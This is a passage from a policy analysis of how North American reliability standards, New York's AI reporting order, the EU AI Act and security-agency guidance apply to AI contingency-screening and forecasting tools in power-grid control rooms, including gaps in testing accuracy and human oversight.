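NERC's TOP-010 and IRO-018 standards come closest to regulating a tool's accuracy. TOP-010 applies to transmission companies and balancing authorities, and *IRO-018-1(i)* places matching duties on reliability coordinators.

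Both standards first require companies to have criteria for judging the quality of live data, a way to show that quality to operators, and a procedure for dealing with problems. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives examples of suspect data, such as readings that are out of range, out of date or entered by hand. If a meter that feeds the screening model freezes, the company's procedure should catch it. But the requirement covers only "Real-time data", so the company has no duty under this standard to find out whether the vendor trained the model on months of readings from the same frozen meter.

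Companies also need "criteria for evaluating the quality of analysis" in their Real-time Assessments. The endorsed guidance, NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019), leaves the choice of criteria "up to the individual TOP or RC", meaning the transmission company or reliability coordinator. Most of its examples concern whether conventional software is running properly: how many iterations it needed, how many contingencies it could not solve, and how long ago it last finished. A neural network would score perfectly on all of these whether it missed 1 per cent or 5 per cent of harmful contingencies.

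NERC also suggests some more useful criteria, such as mismatches with real-time data. A company could compare the model's flows with measured ones, but this would test only how well the model represents the present grid. To find missed contingencies, the company would have to run the full calculation for all 2,000 from time to time and count the harmful ones the model left out.

A company may adopt that count as one of its criteria. It would then have to do the count, because the standard requires companies to implement their own procedures, and an auditor can ask for dated logs as proof. A company that chose running time as its only criterion could also comply. In IRO-018, NERC grades the severity of a violation by how many of the three required elements the procedure lacks, or by whether the organisation implemented it at all, and the scale has no grade for weak criteria.

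The 2019 guidance also recommends combining several measures into one performance index. Engineers could set a severe warning at three standard deviations from the index's usual value. But if the model were retrained monthly and engineers recalculated the normal range from the latest month each time, the index might never trigger a warning, even if the miss rate rose by half a percentage point a month, or six points over a year. Comparing each version of the model with a fixed standard avoids this problem.

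NERC expects companies to monitor the quality of their assessments around the clock, but it does not require them to show operators the results of that monitoring, and support staff may watch them instead. An operator could therefore act on the screening model's output while an engineer elsewhere is looking at a warning about it.

Both standards also require "an alarm process monitor", which notifies operators when the alarm software fails. NERC explains that the monitor must keep working when the alarm software stalls, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003. An auditor could ask for system specifications or operator logs. The monitor protects the delivery of warnings to operators, but it does not help if the model runs normally and leaves out a dangerous contingency.

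Reliability coordinators have to keep evidence about the quality of their analysis for only a rolling 30 days, unless an enforcement body asks for longer. A coordinator using the model in the example could have deleted all the March evidence by 1 May, when the next version arrives. Its engineers then couldn't use those records to compare the March and April versions. Auditors may ask for other evidence covering the whole period since the last audit, but that evidence might not include the model's individual predictions.

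These duties also depend on how the company uses the model. If the power-flow program calculated all 2,000 contingencies and the model only ranked the results for display, the company could argue that the model was not part of its Real-time Assessment. The quality criteria might then not apply to the model, even if operators relied on its ranking and rarely looked below the top ten.

### Operator certification and training

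The PER standards cover the people who use these tools. PER-003 requires companies to staff real-time positions with certified operators. PER-005 requires companies to list the tasks that matter for reliability, build a training programme around that list, and check that each operator can perform the tasks. An auditor could ask for the certificates, the task list and the training records.

When the company introduces the screening model, it has to consider whether the operators' tasks have changed. If the task list already includes "review contingency analysis results", the company may decide that the tasks are the same and leave the model's typical errors out of the training. The standards do not require companies to have operators practice with planted errors or to measure how many wrong recommendations operators catch. Updating the model every month makes training harder, because an operator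 who learned the weaknesses of the March version may not know those of the April version.

The quality of training will matter more if companies use AI to make up for a shortage of experienced staff. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, suggests that AI tools would "permit operators with less experience to perform tasks of a more senior operator". NERC presents this as a benefit, but a less experienced operator is also less likely to notice that a familiar danger is missing from the model's list.

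### Changes to critical software

CIP-010 is a cybersecurity standard about change control, the procedure a company uses to record, test and approve changes to its systems. It applies to computer systems the company has classified as having a high or medium impact on the grid.

The version now in force relies on a baseline, a recorded description of what should be on each system. *CIP Evidence Request Tool Release Notes v10*, from Texas RE, the regional enforcement body for Texas, shows that auditors ask for "the baseline configuration installed in production". An audit guide to an earlier version, from the Midwest body MRO, lists custom software, open network ports and security patches among the baseline items. The company must authorise and document any departure from the baseline.

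Whether this covers the monthly update depends on how the vendor packages it. If the new weights come with a new version of the program, the baseline changes and the company has to authorise the update. If they come as a data file that the existing program reads, the recorded version number may stay the same. *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities, warns about this gap. It adds that changes may also bypass the normal process when a vendor switches on a new feature in a product the utility approved years ago, or when an employee connects an approved tool to a new data source.

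A new version will replace the current one in 2028. FERC approved it on 19 March 2026, along with ten other cybersecurity standards, to accommodate virtualisation, which lets several simulated computers share the same hardware (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions*, 2026).

NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires companies to authorise changes only if they "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls", such as password rules, network access or protection against malicious code. Retraining a model could raise its miss rate from 1 to 5 per cent without altering any of these controls, so the standard would not require companies to authorise the update.

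The other main requirements have the same focus:

- **Testing.** For high-impact systems, the company must test authorised changes before putting them into use, and record the results. The tests have to show that security controls still work, not that predictions are still accurate.
- **Source and integrity.** Before installing software, the company must verify who supplied it and that nobody has tampered with it, if the supplier provides a way to do so. This could detect a forged update, if a weights file counts as software. It would not detect a genuine update that made the model worse.
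- **Monitoring.** At least once every 35 days, the company must check high-impact systems for unauthorised changes to security controls. Even if the check included model files, it could miss a whole version. A model installed the day after one check and replaced 30 days later would be gone before the next.

An auditor could ask for change records, test results and a list of the differences between the test system and the live one. Companies must keep this evidence for three years, compared with 30 days for evidence about the quality of a coordinator's analysis. If a company chose to put model updates through the same process, it would have a lasting record of when it installed each version and who approved it.

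### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

One advantage of technology-neutral rules is that a utility cannot escape responsibility by blaming its software or its vendor. If the vendor in the example ran the model on its own computers and sent only the results, the utility would, in NERC's words, remain "responsible to assure the quality of those results". It would also have to make sure the vendor gave it enough data to judge them. Another advantage is that the rules do not become outdated when the technology changes, because the duty to assess the grid every 30 minutes applies equally to a conventional program and a neural network.

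A numerical limit on missed events would also be hard to write. NERC notes that criteria suitable for one company may not suit another. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 independent harmful cases, and a model used for only a month will not encounter that many on the real grid. The company would have to test the model on calculated cases instead, and the regulator would have to specify how to choose them.

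Regulators can also examine how grid operators work in practice, beyond the wording of the standards. *Real-time Assessments* (2021), a joint review by FERC, NERC and the regional bodies, covered seven technical areas, including data quality, backup study tools and model management. Ampyx Cyber argues that utilities can control AI mainly with the people and procedures they already have, as long as they first list where they use it.

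The main objection is that holding a utility responsible for results works only if bad results become visible. A missed contingency usually does no harm, because the equipment does not fail at that moment. Suppose a model misses one harmful contingency for a total of 50 hours a year, and the equipment fails at random about once every ten years (87,600 hours). The chance that it fails during those 50 hours is 50 / 87,600, or about 0.06 per cent a year. If all of the roughly 180 transmission companies in North America used such a model, such a failure would happen at one of them about once every ten years. The real risk could be higher, since storms and heat make failures more likely when the grid is already under stress. Even so, most companies could use a poor model for decades without an incident.

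The objection is convincing about testing. The present rules make clear who is responsible for a missed overload, but an auditor could examine all the evidence listed in the measures and not find the rise from 1 to 5 per cent unless the company had chosen to count missed events. Closing this gap might not require a special rule for AI. NERC could require such a count for any tool that decides which contingencies receive a full calculation, whether the tool learned from data or follows rules an engineer wrote.

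In its April 2024 comments, NERC did not propose a standard for testing AI models. Its preliminary view was that AI could help with state estimation, power-flow calculations, demand forecasts and the prediction of equipment failures. It compiled this list from public material, including some AI-generated text. NERC committed to monitoring the risks, such as rising electricity demand and cybersecurity. It later published a white paper with advice on AI in control rooms, but following that advice is voluntary.

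### New York's reporting requirement

New York's audit of AI use by its electric, gas and water utilities relies on disclosure instead. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the state's Public Service Commission issued an order on 17 September 2026 giving the utilities until 16 November to file a written inventory of every use of AI in their operations. They must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the Commission will compare with "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks".

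According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must report twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

The Commission explained that AI systems can invent information, contain biases, fail because of configuration errors or cyberattacks, and break down under unfamiliar conditions. It believes these weaknesses could affect the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure, and notes that utilities already use AI to predict outages and electricity use. Con Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI to find possible equipment problems before they affect customers or public safety. National Grid told The News International that it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and regulatory compliance.

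The order defines AI broadly, to include any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by people. Read literally, this could include conventional contingency analysis, which predicts overloads and influences what operators do. One utility might list such programs while another leaves them out, so the number of entries in an inventory will be a poor measure of how much a company depends on machine learning.

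If the company in the example were a New York utility, it would have to list the screening model, identify it as machine learning and disclose its procedure for vendor updates. Because the vendor retrains the model monthly, operators would start using about six new versions between reports. Neither news account mentions a duty to report missed events or false alarms, so the Commission would learn that the model existed but might not learn that it had become worse in April. The Commission's review of procedures could still reveal the underlying weakness if the company had to disclose that nobody tests a new version before operators start using it.

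## AI laws and guidance for critical infrastructure

New York requires its utilities to disclose the AI they use. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, goes further and governs how companies design, test and supervise some AI systems. Its main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and most grid forecasting systems probably do not qualify. The other AI-specific texts discussed below are non-binding advice.

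### When the European duties start

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and many countries had not set up authorities to enforce the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore postponed the duties. The new date for high-risk tools in electricity supply is 2 December 2027.

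Under a weaker duty that already covers all AI systems, including ordinary demand forecasting tools, companies must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". The 2026 amendment makes clear that they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy, so a utility could probably comply by running a course, even if staff still could not recognise a bad forecast after taking it.

Older tools may stay outside the high-risk rules for much longer. If a company lawfully sells or starts using one unit of a system before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design does not change. A vendor that first sells a contingency-screening model in November 2027 could sell it unchanged in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

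A "significant change" to the design ends the exemption, but it is unclear whether retraining counts as one. In the earlier example, monthly retraining raised a screening model's miss rate from 1 to 5 per cent. The vendor could argue that retraining changed only the weights, not the design. A regulator could reply that the weights determine which contingencies the model misses.

### What makes a grid tool high-risk

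The Act lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk, one of which is critical infrastructure. A tool for electricity supply belongs on the list if its maker intends it as a "safety component". Since July 2026, this has meant a component that either

- has the intended purpose of preventing or mitigating risks to the health and safety of people or property, or
- would endanger people or property if it failed or malfunctioned.

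Legislators added that tools meant only to assist users, improve performance or make a service more efficient do not have a safety function.

The most detailed interpretation is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published before the new definition became law. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and the Commission expected to finish the guidelines by the end of the year. Such guidelines are not binding, but courts can take them into account.

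The Commission reads the law narrowly and would treat a tool as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. A member state must also have formally identified the company using the tool as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national transmission company but not at a small local one. A vendor may not know which of its customers have been identified as critical, because companies do not have to reveal this, but customers can demand a compliant product without giving the reason.

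The table gives the Commission's examples that are closest to the forecasts and warnings a control room uses.

| Tool | High-risk? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warning of a coming outage, sent to the control room | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator decides what to do |
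| Forecast of grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | There is no direct link between the forecast and harm |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It only adds to the information behind a decision |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart because an operator who checks an anomaly in line flows is usually making a decision about load distribution or stability. A vendor could describe the same product either way, and its classification depends on the purpose the vendor states.

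### Whether advice to an operator counts

The European Commission states that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk class just by adding an approval button for an operator. Narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work and improvements to something a person has already finished are exempt, but the vendor has to show that the tool's task is one of these. The Commission would also assess linked components together, so if a language model, a forecasting model and a display jointly influence a decision, the vendor cannot escape the rules by having each one classified separately.

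Even so, the Commission excludes tools that are merely "supportive" or "informational", and most advisory forecasts fit that description. It reasons that a wrong outage warning does not itself cause an outage. This is true of the software, but an operator who believes a false warning may disconnect customers to prevent a cascade that would not have happened.

The Commission's example also covers only false alarms, not missed events, in which the tool gives no warning and the operator assumes all is well. FirstEnergy's operators made that assumption in August 2003 when their alarm program stopped working. The Commission's best answer is that an outage warning is only one of several safety measures, so another should catch the problem. That answer is good as long as the other measures are still in place.

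The draft allows for this by having assessors consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The screening model in the earlier example picks 200 of 2,000 contingencies for full calculation. If a power-flow program also calculated the other 1,800, the model would have a backup and there would be little reason to call it high-risk. Without that calculation, nothing else in the process would find a harmful contingency the model left out.

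The case for calling the model high-risk is then much stronger, but the vendor could still argue that a missed overload need not damage the grid physically, because protective relays disconnect an overloaded line before it is destroyed. In a cascade, relays can protect nearly all the equipment and still leave millions of people without power. A test based on the physical integrity of the infrastructure does not fit such a failure well, although the Act's recitals give large-scale danger to life and disruption of society as the reason for regulating critical infrastructure.

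The Act's definition also covers a component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", and it does not require the danger to be direct. A court could decide that a component meets this definition if it misses a contingency that blacks out a city, regardless of the Commission's examples.

It is equally unclear whether predicting equipment failure counts as a safety function. The Commission's general list of safety functions includes detecting worn parts that need maintenance, if neglecting them could directly lead to physical harm, which seems to cover a model that predicts transformer fires. But the Commission's examples for roads and gas pipelines exclude predictive maintenance, on the grounds that the other safety systems work without it. Transformers also have relays and routine inspections, but these did not prevent the fire at North Hyde.

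The Florence School reports that stakeholders and researchers often call the definition of a safety component too narrow. One of their examples is software that manages customers' demand. The argument for a narrow definition is that the high-risk duties are expensive, so a utility that had to meet them for every demand forecast might keep using a less accurate method. The cost would be easier to justify for a tool that replaces an existing check than for one that adds to it.

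### What the Act requires of a high-risk tool

If the screening model counts as high-risk, the Act divides the duties between its *provider*, the company that develops it, and its *deployer*, the company that uses it. A grid company that builds a tool for its own control room is both. The Act also covers a provider outside Europe if it sells its system there (see the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

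**Risk management and testing.** Under Article 9, the provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and keep reviewing them while the system is in use. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen before testing begins. For the screening model, it might set a maximum miss rate of 1 per cent, or 5 per cent if it could defend that as appropriate to the tool's purpose.

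Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the setting in which customers will use the system, and as free of errors as possible. This covers a gap in the North American standards, whose data-quality rules apply only to live data. Deployers must also supply suitable input data where they control it.

**Accuracy.** Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life. The European Commission's summary of the article adds that providers must declare this level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The choice of metric matters because overall accuracy can barely change when a model misses a harmful contingency. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 contingencies are harmful, and the model always selects 200. If it selects all 20, it classifies 1,820 contingencies correctly, an accuracy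 of 91.0 per cent. If it misses one, accuracy falls to 90.9 per cent, while the miss rate rises from zero to 5 per cent.

Article 15 also requires resilience to errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and compares their wording with what machine-learning researchers can measure. Under Article 15(2), in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the Commission is to "encourage" the development of benchmarks. Benchmarks for grids would require realistic data that companies seldom share. In July 2026, the Commission proposed a separate law that would require transmission and distribution companies to set up a voluntary framework for exchanging grid data, partly for developing and testing AI tools.

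Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and both provider and deployer must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An engineer could therefore use the logs in the summer to compare the March and April versions of the screening model, which would not be possible under the 30-day retention period for North American reliability coordinators. But the Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so a grid tool's logs might omit the line ratings or the contingency list that an investigator would need.

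**Human oversight.** In the consolidated text of Article 14 published by the European Commission, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it in any particular case;
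- stop the system in a safe state.

The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the control room no longer runs a full contingency analysis, stopping a forecasting tool safely requires having the conventional program ready to take over.

A substantial modification to an AI system requires a new compliance assessment. Changes to a system that keeps learning after release are exempt if the provider described them and their effect on performance in its original documents. If the provider had promised a miss rate below 2 per cent after every retraining, the April version of the screening model would exceed that limit. A vague description, such as monthly retraining on recent data, would give a regulator much less to check the model against.

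The provider must monitor the system after release and report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A blackout that ends after ten hours is serious, but lawyers could dispute whether it is irreversible. If it killed someone or seriously harmed property, it would be reportable either way. A missed overload that caused no damage would not be reportable, so the authorities would learn little about near misses.

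Providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance before release, without an outside body. Authorities can inspect the documents later, and the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The fine does not compensate anyone harmed, and the Florence School of Regulation points out that European product-liability law does not cover damage to the electricity network from a malfunctioning AI system. A grid company seeking compensation would therefore have to rely on national law.

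### Advice from security agencies, regulators and standards bodies

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several other countries published joint principles on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The four principles are to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies' main concern is security, but much of their advice applies equally to forecasting errors that no attacker caused.

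They advise grid companies and other infrastructure owners to ask first whether an established method would work, a step the European Act does not require. They are also firmer about language models, which they think should almost certainly not make safety decisions in such settings. A language-model assistant that only retrieves calculated flows would fit this advice better than one that decides which customers to disconnect.

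The British regulator Ofgem issued guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. It recommends good practice in governance, risk assessment and staff competence to make AI safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. Ofgem expects companies to take more care where the risks are greater. The guidance adds no new legal duties, but a British utility's existing duties still apply when it uses AI, much as NERC's standards do in North America.

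The international standards bodies ISO and IEC address the narrower engineering question of whether a learned component can be part of a system that people depend on for safety. Their 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, contains no requirements, but it offers a useful way to sort uses of AI by their influence on the safety function. In some uses, the AI is part of the safety function and may make decisions automatically. In others, it influences the safety function only indirectly. In the rest, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function so well that its errors cannot affect it.

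The report also sorts AI into three groups by how well engineers can check it. Existing safety standards are enough for some simple models, others need additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for the third group. A small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might be in the first group, while a large neural network would not be.

The report describes designs that limit the damage when an AI cannot be fully checked. A conventional program can confine the AI's output to a safe range, or a detector can switch to a conventional backup when the AI behaves abnormally. In a control room, the first design might let the AI choose only among substation configurations that engineers have already approved. The second might return to full contingency analysis when the predicted flows stop matching meter readings. Neither would help with a wrong prediction that looked normal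 and stayed within the permitted range.

The table compares the European law with the advice from CISA and its partners.

| Point | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Figure fixed by the Act | CISA and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test against thresholds the provider chose in advance | None | Test before deployment and keep testing |
| Limits on inputs | Use data that suit the intended setting | None | Check the quality of operational data and protect them |
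| Human authority | People can override or stop the system | None for grid tools | People stay responsible for safety decisions |
| Monitoring and change control | Keep logs, monitor performance, reassess after substantial changes | Logs kept for at least six months | Monitor the AI and keep a way to work without it |
| Incident reporting | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | Include AI in incident-response plans |

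The figures in the Act all concern paperwork and deadlines. It sets no maximum miss rate, false-alarm rate or forecast error, and neither do CISA, Ofgem or the ISO/IEC report, so a grid company that wants such limits has to set its own.

### Human oversight without a test of whether it works

The lack of a pass mark is most controversial for human oversight. A provider can measure a model's miss rate by running it on known cases, but Article 14 gives no method for measuring whether an operator would catch the misses. Two control rooms with the same tool, override button and training course on automation bias could have compliance files that look identical, even if operators catch 90 per cent of the tool's errors in one room and 20 per cent in the other.

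Some researchers think the requirement may also give false comfort. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," the economist Johannes Walter told the privacy association IAPP in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He added that people do not always judge an AI's decisions well, partly because they often cannot see how it reached them.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, focus on the duty to keep people aware of automation bias. They consider this duty hard to enforce because an authority would have to establish what someone was aware of. They also object that it falls mainly on the provider, although the causes of the bias include the system's design and the context of its use. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it does not decide how many alarms an operator handles at once or how many people work the night shift. The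 deployer's duty to choose competent staff covers part of this, but competent people also miss errors when they are busy and the tool is usually right.

Operators who know about automation bias may also still fail to check AI predictions adequately. In the process-plant experiment described earlier, even trainees who had practised with wrong diagnoses did not check everything. An authority that asked only whether operators knew about automation bias would not discover this.

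*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes two options for an authority. It can use a checklist, which takes few resources but may approve oversight that does not work, or require an experiment with real users, which is much more informative but takes many resources and applies only to the setting in which it took place. It is also unclear when a company should repeat the experiment. At the earlier estimate of 100 hours for each of 20 operators, repeating a realistic test after every monthly update of the screening model would take more than half of the operators' working time.

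Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" rather than a single test, because it covers tools that mark exams, sort job applications, assess asylum claims and monitor power lines. A rule that operators must catch 90 per cent of errors might be too strict for a planner who has a day to check and far too lax for software that can disconnect a hospital. The article does set a specific rule for one use, remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

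This answer is a convincing objection to using one pass mark for every use, but a less convincing reason not to measure at all. Article 15 of the Act already allows for varied uses. It sets no level of accuracy, but requires the provider to declare one and name the metric. Legislators could similarly require companies to state what share of planted errors their operators caught, how many correct recommendations the operators rejected, and under what conditions. A grid company could then compare two tools, and an authority could ask why a result of 20 per cent was good enough.

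Technical standards could add such a test without a change in the law, because a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to draw on research into automation bias. But the standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers providers' internal quality management. The others, including any that might specify how to test human oversight, were still in development.
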